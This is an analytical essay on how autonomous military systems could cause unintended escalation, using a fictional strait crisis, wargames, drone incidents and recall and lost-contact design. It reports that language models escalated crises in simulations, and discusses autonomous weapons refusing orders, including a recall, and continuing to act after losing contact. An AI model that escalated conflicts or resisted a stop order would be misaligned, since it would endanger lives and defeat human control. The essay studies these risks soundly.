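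The two sides also used autonomy differently. China left many decisions to AI but still had crews in much of its force, while the allies kept people in charge of decisions and fielded mostly uncrewed machines. RAND considers the allied combination less likely to escalate than the Chinese one, because people have a better chance to intervene and an attack kills fewer of them. But the allies' caution let China choose when the conflict would escalate. A government that fears losing the initiative in this way may copy China's riskier combination.

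Players also changed their autonomy settings to signal resolve. The missile defences in the Senkaku exercise may have been such a signal, a mild form of Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. If so, it did not prevent the blockade. Brell might also have trouble reading such a signal from Averna, since a boat looks much the same from outside in any software mode. RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict.

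This was one game, and other players might have made peace after the cargo ship sank. No second group played the same crisis with ordinary crewed forces, so nobody can say how much of the escalation came from autonomy. In a game played by people, someone also has to decide how machines that react in a fraction of a second would behave, and that decision may reflect what the designers already expect. War on the Rocks, a website on defence, describes small numbers of runs with uncontrolled variables as the norm in wargaming, because resources are limited.

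A single game can still reveal a possibility that its designers missed. Wong cites Schelling's remark that even intelligent people cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. In this game, the players found that attacks on machines could lead to heavy casualties.

### When the lost aircraft has no pilot

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg used wargames to place national security professionals in crises that were alike except that the opponent shot down a drone in some and a crewed aircraft in others. None of the teams that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate, according to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's report of a talk he gave. He calls this "restrained retaliation".

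Such a clean split is stronger evidence when there are more teams. If half the teams would have retaliated whatever the opponent shot down, chance alone would put all of those teams in the crewed version one time in six with two teams in each version, one time in 20 with three, and one time in 252 with five. Lin-Greenberg also checked the result with a survey experiment, which can include many more people but gives them less time to imagine themselves in the crisis.

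In these games, the teams that lost a drone held back even though they knew the opponent had fired on purpose. This is a stronger objection to premise 4 than the possibility that ministers would recognize an accident. If Brell's boat sinks Averna's uncrewed boat, Averna may hold back without ever working out why it happened.

However, the experiment covers only one kind of clash. In the earlier example of accidental escalation, Averna's autonomous boat sinks a Brellian patrol craft with sailors aboard. Brell has then lost people, so the restraint that Lin-Greenberg found gives no reason to expect a mild response. The aircraft in his games were also remotely piloted, and a team lost one of them rather than a swarm guarding its coast. A government might tolerate losing one boat but fear that losing forty in a minute was the start of an invasion.

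The same restraint can encourage governments to take more risks. This is a form of *moral hazard*, the tendency to take greater risks when someone or something else bears the consequences. In *The Remote Revolution*, the book on which he based the talk, Lin-Greenberg (2025) accepts that drones make conflict more frequent, but argues that each operation is less likely to grow into a broader war. He writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder" (quoted in MIT Security Studies Program, *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*).

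Whether more frequent but milder incidents make war less likely overall depends on how many more there are and how much less likely each is to start a war. Suppose that crewed patrols in the strait lead to ten incidents a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of starting a war. The chance of war in a year is then about 40 per cent. Uncrewed boats might cut the risk per incident to 1 per cent. If they raise the number of incidents to 30, the yearly chance of war falls to 26 per cent, but if they raise it to 60, the chance rises to 45 per cent. At about 51 incidents a year, the uncrewed boats would carry the same yearly risk of war as the crewed patrols.

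The wargames help to estimate the risk per incident but not the number of incidents, because every game begins after one side has sent an aircraft and another has shot it down. Estimating the number of incidents requires looking at how governments use their drones.

### Drones in real confrontations

The Forge uses four real incidents, three with drones and one with a warship's automated defences, to argue that these systems make unintended escalation more likely. People made the important decisions in all four, and nobody had released a weapon to choose its own targets. These cases are evidence about crews and how governments respond to incidents and errors, but not about machines fighting each other.

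In 2023 a Russian fighter tried to dump fuel on the sensors of an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea and collided with it. Jonathan Panter, a researcher cited in The Forge, thinks Russian commanders probably judged that damaging a drone would not provoke a severe American response, since no Americans were at risk. The United States did not retaliate with force. The absence of a crew seems to have made Russia more willing to act and the United States less willing to escalate, as Lin-Greenberg's theory predicts. But Panter is inferring what the commanders thought, and the pilot may simply have flown too close.

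Two sources interpret Iran's destruction of an American Global Hawk surveillance drone in June 2019 differently. According to The World (2022), an American radio programme that discussed Lin-Greenberg's research, the incident could have started a wider war because the drone was expensive and tensions were high, but it was difficult to start a war over lost equipment. The Forge cites the incident as a warning, arguing that Iran fired because it expected the loss of a drone to change little, and that Iran was wrong, since President Trump ordered a strike. He cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, out of concern about escalation and proportionality. The United States instead carried out cyberattacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries.

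Both readings have some merit. The lack of a crew probably encouraged Iran to fire and then helped Trump hold back, although he had first approved a strike. The Forge counts the cyberattacks as escalation because they extended the conflict into another domain. But they also let the US respond without bombing anyone, so it seems odd to treat them as evidence that drones make wars more likely. The Forge's argument is better supported by how close the strike came to happening. Trump had an hour to change his mind, which would not have been enough if software had already been carrying out the response.

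The confrontation between Israel and Iran in February 2018 escalated further. An Iranian drone, which The Forge describes as armed, flew from Syria into Israeli airspace, and Israel shot it down. Israel decided that destroying the drone would not deter more flights, so it bombed the airbase the drone had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid, and Israel responded by attacking Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange ended after Russia intervened.

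Iran probably would not have risked a crewed aircraft against Israel's air defences, so the lack of a crew made the flight more likely. It did not make Israel's response calmer, but Lin-Greenberg's experiment gives no reason to expect that it would. His teams had lost a drone, whereas Israel had found one in its airspace and was worried about what it might do there. Israel attacked more heavily after it lost a crewed aircraft, much as the RAND game changed when the submarine sank. A government or an air-defence crew made the decision at every step, but the sequence is still a reason to worry that clashes between uncrewed systems will spread to crewed forces.

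The Forge calls all three drone incidents examples of moral hazard, but the label fits the Iranian flight into Israel best, because Iran could take the risk with no crew to lose. In the Black Sea collision, the Russian aircraft had a pilot, and the Russians may have been bolder because the American drone had no crew. This difference matters in the strait because Averna can choose to be as cautious with its uncrewed boats as it would be with sailors, but it cannot stop Brell from being more willing to ram or shoot at boats that are empty.

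These incidents became well known because they were serious, so they cannot show how often the loss of a drone leads to wider fighting. A fair count would have to include the drones that governments lost with little publicity, and those cases would probably support Lin-Greenberg's argument.

### The airliner over the Gulf

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which had the automated Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. According to The Forge, Aegis mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter and the crew fired despite conflicting data. The US Navy's investigation found instead that Aegis had worked as designed and had recorded the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

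The case is relevant to the part of premise 4 that says a government will treat an error as deliberate. The United States insisted that the shooting was an accident, but Iran's leaders called it an act of aggression, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. Iranian leaders still bring up the shooting decades later. The case is not evidence about the other part, missing crews, because no drone was involved and there were people on both the ship and the airliner.

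But Iran did not start a wider war with the United States. Later that month, after eight years of fighting, it accepted the United Nations' terms for a ceasefire with Iraq. A government can believe the worst about an attack and still decide that it is in no position to escalate. In the first-strike model, ministers would have had a very high estimate of hostile intent and an even higher threshold for acting on it. Iran was exhausted and much weaker than the United States, so two evenly matched rivals might behave differently.

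### Would people forgive a machine's mistake?

Ministers who are certain that an attack was an accident may still want revenge, or may blame the rival for deploying such a weapon at all. No published experiment seems to have tested this by telling people that a rival's autonomous weapon had killed their compatriots by mistake and asking how their country should respond. The closest studies measure blame in other settings, or people's support for their own side's weapons.

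In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham report three studies with 628 participants in total. Participants read short accounts of harm in settings such as automated driving, medicine and military decision-making, where a person and a machine had each acted independently. The researchers varied whether each had broken a norm. In the first two studies, participants blamed a person or machine more for breaking a norm, and the increase did not differ between the two. If states judge each other in the same way, blaming the software would be a poor excuse when an autonomous boat breaks a known rule. But the participants were judging strangers in invented cases and, unlike a state that has just been attacked, had no reason to fear another attack.

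*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) used three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans to test how the degree of autonomy affects support for military force, trust in the systems, and the blame that drone operators receive when a mistake kills civilians. This matters to a government that wants to use such weapons, but it doesn't show how the victims' country would respond, because a public that excuses its own operators may be much less forgiving of an enemy's.

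*Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment on a large American sample, found that attitudes to autonomous weapons depended significantly on whether people thought the weapons made more mistakes than systems under human control. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports on a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. It found that information about targeting risks had similar effects in all four countries, and that whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

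These experiments measure approval before anything has gone wrong, but they suggest a problem that could arise after an accident. A government that wants public support has a reason to emphasize how accurate its weapons are. If Averna has spent years publicly telling its citizens that its boats almost never make mistakes, Brell has less reason to believe that the sinking of its patrol craft was a mistake.

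A wargame at Stanford University's Hoover Institution comes closer to the situation in premise 4. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing a senior Chinese general in a crisis over Taiwan. His side thought it was being cautious. A few days later, the AI-enabled system malfunctioned, fired on an American vessel and killed some of the people aboard. American politicians and journalists demanded retaliation, US ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and the Chinese players heard that an American alliance with Taiwan was close.

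This is almost exactly the accident the argument is about, but the designers scripted it. The game could test what players do after a malfunction, such as whether they apologize, deny it or prepare for war, but not how likely the malfunction was or whether a real American public would demand revenge for one.

### Does an opponent's AI make people more afraid?

In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, ran crisis games with experienced players to test part of the fear behind a first strike. The games randomly varied what players knew about a rival's AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this knowledge had little effect on how much risk of escalation they saw.

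The finding weakens the idea that AI on the other side is frightening in itself. In the first-strike model, it would mean that a rival's use of AI hardly changes the believed chance of an attack. However, the players were judging how far a rival had adopted AI, which is more abstract than an armed swarm a few miles from their own ships. People may also pay little attention to a danger they have never seen, but a great deal after the first accident.

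### Language models in the cabinet room

Some researchers have replaced the human players with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These experiments test what a model would advise or decide in a minister's job, not how autonomous weapons behave when they meet in the field. An autonomous boat needs software that classifies radar and camera signals in fractions of a second, and its reaction to a sudden turn has little to do with what a chatbot writes about a crisis.

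In 2024 Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme, had five AI models act as strategic decision-makers in fictional crises that resembled Russia's invasion of Ukraine or a Chinese threat to Taiwan. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama-2 Chat (Hirsh 2025, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*). Futurism, a technology news site, reports that AI systems in such exercises tend to escalate conflicts that people would have calmed, and quotes Schneider: "It’s almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation." AI companies have since replaced all five models with far more capable ones, so her results describe those older models better than current ones.

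*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compares language models with people in the same crisis, a comparison needed to interpret any tendency to escalate. Its researchers had 107 national security experts play out a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the players in separate runs. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly in particular actions. Their behaviour also depended on which model the researchers used, and on whether it decided for the team directly or first simulated a discussion among the players. A ministry that tested one model in one set-up could therefore learn little about how another would behave.

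*Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes a game about Taiwan that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in December 2023, based on a Stanford design. The game had two US National Security Councils, one made up of people and the other of AI. Institute staff played China and responded to each council separately. This made the game more realistic, because each council dealt with the consequences of its own choices, but it also made the comparison harder to interpret. After the first turn the two councils faced different Chinese moves, so a later difference between them might have come from the staff playing China.

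Running a language model through the same crisis thousands of times gives a more precise picture of that model, but it doesn't solve the problem of small numbers in human wargames. Another article in War on the Rocks calls it a "category error" to treat games played entirely by language models as wargaming. Human games are valuable, according to the article, because they show how people reason under pressure, such as which intelligence they dismiss or whether working in a team makes them more aggressive. Language models have no experience of losing sailors or facing elections, so they are a weak guide to whether Averna's cabinet would go to war over a boat.

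The simulations are more relevant if cabinets begin to rely on such models for advice. Averna's ministers might have ten minutes to decide whether the clash in the strait was an accident, and a model that tends to recommend force would push them towards treating it as an attack. A cautious model could also cause trouble if the other side cannot understand what it recommends. In the RAND game, the Chinese AI's plan to use very limited force, blockading one port with one destroyer, left the Americans unsure what China wanted.

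## How a deployed weapon is recalled, and what happens when the link is cut

If Averna's boats sink a Brellian patrol craft by mistake, Averna's president can telephone Brell to apologize, but her apology will mean little if the boats sink another craft ten minutes later. Premise 5 is that nobody can reliably recall such weapons, least of all after losing command of them. The evidence comes mostly from weapon designs, military guidance and arithmetic, because armed forces publish little about how their weapons respond to a recall or a broken link.

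### Recalls, aborts, off switches and timers

A recall ends a weapon's whole mission but leaves it running, so it can steer and report its position on the way home.

An abort stops one attack and lets the mission continue. In an example Scharre retells from the Kosovo war, the crew of an American F-15E launched a guided weapon on 17 April 1999 at what they believed was a Serbian radar. The weapons officer steered it using the picture from a sensor in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The abort worked because the officer was watching, had a live link and did not need to ask permission. Commanders often send autonomous weapons because they expect to have no such link.

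An off switch shuts the machine down wherever it is. The boat can no longer shoot, but it drifts, and Brell can tow it away and study its software. Scharre points out that today's supervised air-defence weapons are on ships and bases, alongside people who can disable them by hand if the software stops responding. Nobody can do that on an uncrewed boat a hundred miles away, where the off switch is software that depends on a radio link.

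A built-in expiry, such as a timer, works without any message. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive from which the definition of an autonomous weapon comes, requires something close to a built-in expiry. Training, doctrine and tactics must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. If it has lost contact with every operator, it must end the attack because it cannot get that input.

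A timer that ends a weapon's permission to attack still works when the link is jammed, but nobody can make it expire sooner. If a boat has permission to attack for six hours and a mistake happens in the first, the boat keeps that permission for the other five, and the president has to explain this to Brell.

The United States once built a weapon with limits of this kind but decided the limits were not enough. After the 1991 Gulf War it developed the LOCAAS, which could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. The tests succeeded, but Pentagon leaders never fielded the weapon. Robert Work, the former deputy secretary of defense, writes in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially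 on longer missions or over larger areas. A data link would have let an operator step in, but it would have raised the cost and given an enemy something new to attack.

### How much harm before anyone can stop it

How fast a recall must be depends on the weapon's damage potential, Scharre's measure of the harm it could do before someone corrects it. Damage potential depends on the weapon's warhead, its rate of fire, the ammunition on board and how far it can travel, as well as on the type of target and who else is nearby.

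Suppose a faulty Avernan boat carries four rounds and fires one a minute. If a recall takes two minutes, the boat fires two rounds, and if it takes ten, the boat fires all four, the same as if nobody had recalled it. Averna would gain nothing by cutting the delay from an hour to ten minutes, but would prevent three shots by cutting it from four minutes to one. Scharre adds that identical weapons probably share the same fault, so commanders should add up the damage potential of all of them. Forty boats could fire 160 rounds in four minutes.

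These figures assume that the boat always has something to shoot at. When targets are scarce, a slow recall is still useful, and the weapon's endurance matters more than its rate of fire. Scharre illustrates this with radar-hunting weapons that could all use the same sensor and software, and so make the same mistakes. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar whose location the operator already knows or suspects, so it has little chance to find anything else. The Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Each can destroy only one target, but the Harpy has far more time to find a wrong one. An operator who discovers the fault can refuse to launch more Harpies, but may be unable to recall those already in the air.

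Scharre also imagines a drone with several missiles that could stay airborne for 8 to 24 hours and roam for thousands of miles. If nobody had to approve its attacks, one fault could lead to several wrong attacks in places far apart.

A recall would be pointless for some weapons. The American CBU-105, a semi-autonomous bomb, releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each one picks a vehicle and attacks it within seconds. Work calculates that supervising each munition closely enough to stop it would take 40 operators. He considers a general requirement for live supervision and an off switch unrealistic and undesirable, and warns that it might push commanders towards less precise, unguided weapons. Whatever the law should require, his argument is convincing for munitions that act for a few seconds over an area of 1,500 by 500 feet, but much weaker for a boat that patrols a disputed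 strait for a month.

### The seven steps of a recall

A recall has seven steps. Someone must notice the problem, decide to recall the weapon and send the order. The weapon must receive the order, authenticate it and carry it out. Someone must then confirm that it has done so. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole recall succeeds about 70 per cent of the time.

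Before an operator can recall a malfunctioning weapon, she has to notice the problem. An operator on shore sees mainly what an autonomous boat reports. If the boat has classified a trawler as a warship, it reports a warship, and the attack looks correct on her screen. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the American research organization CNA, draws on hundreds of documents to compile 565 questions that a buyer or commander should ask about an autonomous system. Some concern noticing problems, such as whether the system can detect its own malfunctions, or warn its commander before it does something unlike anything it has done before. The study does not claim that existing weapons can do either.

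An operator who notices something odd may still hesitate to recall the weapon. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp argue that armies will adopt autonomous weapons because the weapons process information faster and more accurately than people, and that people will distrust their own judgement for the same reason. They expect this hesitation to grow as the weapons' record improves.

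Some of this hesitation is rational. Suppose the software is right about a target 99.9 per cent of the time, the operator is right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the software is right about 98 per cent of the time, which is odds of about 53 to 1. The operator should still recall the boat if a wrong attack would do more than 53 times as much harm as a needless recall, even though she is probably mistaken about the target. In a crisis, a wrong attack could easily do that much harm.

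The operator also has her career to consider. Jensen and Sharp want states to hold people responsible for intervening wrongly, unless the intervention was justifiable in the circumstances, whatever its result. Armies would have to apply that exception generously, because an operator who expects trouble for a needless recall, but none for leaving the software alone, will usually leave it alone. She may also lack the authority to recall the whole patrol, since doing so could give Brell control of the strait, and an admiral or a minister may want to make that decision.

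A recall order needs a working transmitter, a person with authority to use it and a path to the weapon. Because the order is very short, a link too weak to carry video may still carry it. Scharre argues that some communication will remain possible in contested areas, because capable armed forces will have jam-resistant links, although with limited range and capacity. An operator in a nearby vehicle could use such a link even when headquarters could not. This counts against the strongest version of premise 5, which assumes that a jammed weapon is completely out of reach. But without video, the operator may not notice the problem that calls for a recall.

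**Accepting.** The weapon has to check that the order is genuine, or anyone could send it home. Stumborg and colleagues include this check in their list for any transfer of control. A stricter check can block more false orders, but it can also reject real ones, for example from a deputy who has taken over from a dead commander and lacks the right credentials. The right balance depends on the order. A false order to attack could start a war, while a false order to stop would cut short one of Averna's patrols, so in a crisis it would make sense for the boats to require less proof for an order to stop than for an order to attack. The case for the lower standard is weaker once a war has begun, because a false order to stop could then lose a battle.

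**Obeying.** Some orders arrive too late, after the boat has fired a missile, or require something it can no longer do, such as returning to port without fuel. Holland Michel's *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* suggests that a computer system may also decline an instruction in order to keep to a higher goal, as a chatbot does when asked how to make mustard gas. He expects that complex autonomous weapons will be able to do the same. This could be a safeguard. Scharre notes that soldiers would probably dismiss a radio order to attack their own side as a clumsy trick, while present machines lack the judgement to do so. But refusal could also prevent a recall, because a boat whose overriding goal is to protect a tanker may have a reason to reject an order to leave it. Designers could avoid this by ranking the order to stop above every other goal, but then checking that the order is genuine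 matters even more.

**Confirming** a recall requires that the weapon report back or that somebody see it stop. Until then the operator does not know whether to try again, and her president cannot truthfully tell Brell that the boats have stopped.

The delays at each step add up. If the operator takes three minutes to notice the problem and her superiors take five to decide, a radio message that arrives in a second adds almost nothing to the total. A navy in that position would shorten its recalls more by giving the operator authority to order them than by buying a faster link.

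### Reaching all two hundred

Recalling every weapon becomes harder as their number grows. Suppose a navy has deployed 200 weapons and each has a 99 per cent chance of receiving the recall order. On average, two will miss it. The chance that all 200 receive it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of reaching all of them with a single message, the navy would need a link that failed about once in 20,000 attempts.

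It can also send the order again. If the two attempts are independent, a weapon misses both only once in 10,000 times, and the chance of reaching all 200 rises to 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 0.98.

Assuming independence is reasonable if weapons miss the message for small, separate reasons, such as a wave briefly covering an antenna, but not if a single cause, such as jamming, blocks every message to every weapon. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of such a blackout. Two attempts then reach all 200 weapons with probability 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93, and no number of repeats can raise this above 0.95. The average number of weapons that miss the recall also rises, from 0.02 to about 10. Nearly all of that average comes from the rare occasions when the navy can reach none of the weapons. A second route to the weapons, which the same cause would not block, would help more than many repeats over the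 first.

Replies can also be lost. If each weapon that receives the first order has a 99 per cent chance of its reply reaching headquarters, the navy should expect to hear nothing from about four weapons. About two of these are returning and about two never received the order, but headquarters cannot tell which are which.

### How command is lost

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the Pentagon's list of possible causes of failure includes degraded communications, jamming and enemy cyber attacks. Jamming usually covers a limited area and ends when the jammer stops or moves away. Damage to a satellite or a ground network can cut off forces over a much larger area, and repairs may take longer than the crisis lasts.

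An attack on a headquarters causes a different problem, because it may leave nobody with the authority to use the radios even if they all still work. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, names the problem of scattered command for the Battle of New Orleans. British and American troops fought that battle in January 1815, two weeks after their negotiators signed a peace treaty in Ghent, because the news had not crossed the Atlantic.

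Forces also cut communications on purpose. A radio transmission can reveal a ship's position, so navies often stay silent. Submerged vessels are hard to reach at any time. Scharre also discusses giving a weapon no link at all to protect it from hackers, which he thinks would be a strange choice. Removing the link closes one way in, but malicious software can still enter during maintenance, and the owner would then have no way to regain control.

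From the boat's side, all of these can look the same. A boat that receives no orders may be out of contact, or headquarters may have nothing to say. One solution is for headquarters to send a short signal every minute, so that the boat can treat silence as a sign of lost contact. If each signal has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, a boat that reacts to every missing signal will raise a false alarm about 14 times a day. If it waits for three missing signals in a row, it will do so only about once in two years, or once every two or three weeks across forty boats. Lost signals also tend to come in clusters, such as when a headland blocks several in succession, which makes false alarms more frequent. Waiting longer avoids more of them, but the boat meanwhile follows orders that may be out of date.

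Stumborg and colleagues also ask whether a weapon can be forbidden to enter places where it might lose its link. This would prevent much of the problem, but armed forces often want autonomous weapons most in those places.

### Acting without orders

A lost-contact rule is what a weapon is programmed to do when it can no longer receive orders. The rules that Stumborg and colleagues list include going home, holding position, self-destruction and carrying on with the last instruction. Each has a price for its owner, gives an enemy a different reason to cut the link, and may look different to the other side in a crisis:

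| Rule | Cost to Averna | What Brell gains by cutting the link | How it may look to Brell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | The patrol ends | An empty strait | A retreat, or a sudden movement of forty armed boats |
| Wait | Fuel, and boats that are easy to hit | Time, and targets that stay put | A pause, or an ambush |
| Disarm | The boats are useless and may be captured | Victory over the patrol without a shot | No visible change, unless the boats sink themselves |
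| Finish the assigned task | No way to cancel it | Little, and it loses the chance of a cancelled attack | An attack that goes on after Averna has offered to stop |
| Continue freely | No control over new attacks | Little, and it faces boats that nobody can restrain | A deliberate campaign |

Even returning and waiting, the mildest rules that keep the boats usable, can cause alarm. If a satellite fails and forty boats turn at once, Brell's officers will see a coordinated manoeuvre that Averna's government did not order and may not know about. The officers also cannot tell by looking whether a boat has disarmed itself.

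Continuing freely causes problems even if the boat never attacks anything by mistake. Scharre compares a weapon that no longer responds to commands to a mad guard dog that its owner's own forces have to avoid. The effect on Brell could be worse. The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* observes that an opponent may come to see such weapons as a danger regardless of what the government that sent them intends, although the same could be said of some powerful military organizations in the Cold War. If Brell thinks Averna has lost control of the boats, it has less reason to bargain and more reason to sink them.

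Scharre sorts the rules for weapons that have lost contact by what they allow the weapons to attack. A "fail-safe" weapon attacks only targets that people approved beforehand, and may defend itself only by non-lethal means such as jamming. A "fail-dangerous" weapon also attacks only pre-approved targets, but may use limited lethal force in self-defence. A "fail-deadly" weapon may also look for new targets and attack them.

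Scharre thinks the fail-dangerous rule might be justified, because any shooting would be limited in scope. That is reasonable in a war, when the weapon is at risk and one more exchange of fire changes little. In a crisis, self-defence is the riskiest permission a boat can have. The Avernan boat was acting in self-defence when it mistook a turn around a fishing net for an attack. Two fail-dangerous boats, each ready to answer an apparent attack, are enough to start an accidental battle, and if Brell has jammed the strait, nobody can order either one to stop. In a crisis at sea, the difference between fail-safe and fail-dangerous therefore matters most, although fail-deadly sounds much more alarming.

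The 2012 edition of the US Department of Defense directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting new targets after losing communications. The rule prevented jamming from turning a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, but it did not cover weapons designed to be autonomous.

Russia may have made a different choice in Ukraine. If Beskrestnov is right about the Russian drones over Kyiv, some of them respond to jamming by looking for a target until they run out of fuel, which is close to continuing freely. Russia was already attacking the city when it made that choice, so it had little reason to fear escalation. An armed force that accepts such a rule in war might choose a different one in a crisis.

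### Why armies resist a rule to disarm

A rule that makes weapons disarm or go home when they lose contact gives the enemy an easy way to defeat them. Brell could jam Averna's forty boats to make them leave, instead of having to sink them. Jamming also kills nobody, so Brell might try it in a crisis in which it would not dare to shoot.

An aggressive rule has the opposite effect. If Brell knows that the boats will fight on without restraint when the link is jammed, it has a good reason not to jam it. This is another version of Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, and it has the same weaknesses. Averna would normally keep the rule secret, and links fail for reasons other than jamming. If a boat loses contact by accident on one day in a thousand, there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one of forty boats will do so in a month. Averna would then have an unrestrained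 boat in the strait even though Brell had done nothing.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, addresses the armies' objection in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy. He argues that a weapon should lose permission to attack as soon as the evidence behind that permission degrades, for instance because its link drops or its sensors become unreliable. He expects critics to reply that an enemy will then jam continuously to create an area safe from attack. He answers that letting a weapon attack on bad information does not overcome the jamming and only treats uncertainty as permission to shoot. He says designers should decide beforehand what a cut-off weapon may still do. It could go on navigating, watching, tracking a target, relaying data or returning to a set area, and it might keep permission to attack certain targets that several of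 its own sensors can confirm.

This deals with half of the objection. Averna's boats would stay in the strait and remain useful, so Brell could not clear the strait just by jamming. But jamming would still give Brell a stretch of water where most of its ships were safe from attack. An admiral could reasonably refuse to accept that loss in a war. The loss would matter much less before a war, because the boats are not supposed to be attacking anybody at that point.

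The best rule for a crisis is therefore a poor one for a war. A navy could give its boats a cautious rule at first and switch them to a wartime rule when fighting starts, but it needs a link to do so, and an enemy is most likely to cut the link at that moment. Without the link, boats with the cautious rule could sit idle through the first hours of a war, and boats with the wartime rule could keep fighting after a ceasefire. Admirals who fear losing the first battle will prefer to risk fighting past a ceasefire, and may want the wartime rule in place before the crisis is settled.

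### When contact returns

Many weapons that lose contact will regain it, because jammers move, satellites recover and ships come out from behind headlands. Oktenli argues that a weapon should lose permission to attack at once but regain it only slowly and on good evidence, rather than going back to what it was allowed to do before as soon as contact returns.

Suppose a boat may attack only while its link quality is above 50 on a scale of 100. If the quality wavers between 48 and 52, the boat will gain and lose permission to attack every few seconds. Thermostats avoid a similar problem by switching the heating on at one temperature and off at another, which engineers call hysteresis. The boat could likewise lose permission below 50 and regain it only after a full minute above 70. Without such a gap, an enemy interfering with the link intermittently could influence when the weapon is free to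 fire.

Oktenli proposes a four-part process instead of a single number, because a short-range defence against missiles needs to recover faster than a loitering weapon near civilians. Designers would state what evidence each kind of action requires and set separate conditions for losing and regaining a permission. A regained permission would lapse if the evidence behind it changed, such as when the boat lost track of the target or received new software. Testers would then attack the recovery process to see whether the weapon regained its permission too early. He thinks existing Pentagon policy already calls for most of this, but does not yet explicitly require testers to record how a weapon's permissions change over time. No trial of the proposal has been published, though its main idea is ordinary engineering.

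His rule covers permission to attack, and a recall needs the opposite rule. A boat that has been out of contact for an hour should wait before it resumes attacking, but it should obey a genuine order to stop within the first second after the link is restored, because Averna may have contact for only that long.

When contact is restored, the commander also won't know everything that happened while the link was down. Jensen and Sharp want armies to build in what they call reentry pathways, through which commanders can override a weapon or at least turn it off, though these do nothing until the link works. They argue that no responsible commander wants a weapon she cannot control, and that she could not fairly be held responsible for one. Work disagrees about responsibility. In his view, the person who starts an attack takes responsibility for whatever uncertainty it involves, even if she cannot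 supervise every step. Both positions are coherent, but Work's is less help to a president in a crisis, who needs to stop the boats as well as hold someone responsible.

When the link does work, the operator has to catch up before she can use it well. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether there is a process for telling the person who takes over a system about the decisions it has already made, since she is now accountable for them. After forty minutes of silence, an Avernan boat might report that it has fired two rounds, that its rudder is damaged and that it has classified a contact as hostile. The operator does not know whether Brell shot first, and her government may have promised a truce in the meantime. But she can order the boat to hold its fire and come home before she understands any of this. She can then read its records once it is out of range.

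## Earlier weapons that could not be called back

Navies faced the problem in premise 5 long before computers existed. A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it, whoever owns the ship, and the navy that laid it cannot signal it to disarm when the war ends. States have since sent out bombers, missiles, submarines and drones that were sometimes or always impossible to recall. These cases show what armed forces do when they cannot communicate with a weapon, and how well their rules for that situation have worked, although none involved two autonomous weapons meeting.

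### Sea mines and the one-hour rule

Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking merchant ships after the peace. Governments responded in 1907 with Hague Convention VIII (text published by the U.S. State Department), which contains an early form of lost-contact rule. A drifting mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed. A weapon can meet these conditions without radio, for instance by using a clock or a switch that a slack cable releases.

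The convention was much weaker on anchored mines that stayed in place. States at war only had to do "their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time. If they stopped watching a minefield, they had to warn shipping, but only as soon as military needs allowed. After the war, each state was to remove its own mines. States whose mines did not yet meet the standard promised to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline.

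It is hard to say how well navies kept the one-hour rule, partly because the treaty hardly ever bound them. It applied only if every state fighting in a war was a party. *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, the treaty's record in the Dutch government's Verdragenbank register, lists Bulgaria as signing in 1907 but gives no ratification. Bulgaria's entry into the First World War in 1915 was therefore enough to free all the other states from the treaty. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the convention's history, finds that it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, although it has influenced the customary law that binds states without a treaty. The convention also covers only contact mines, not modern mines that react to a ship's magnetic field or noise.

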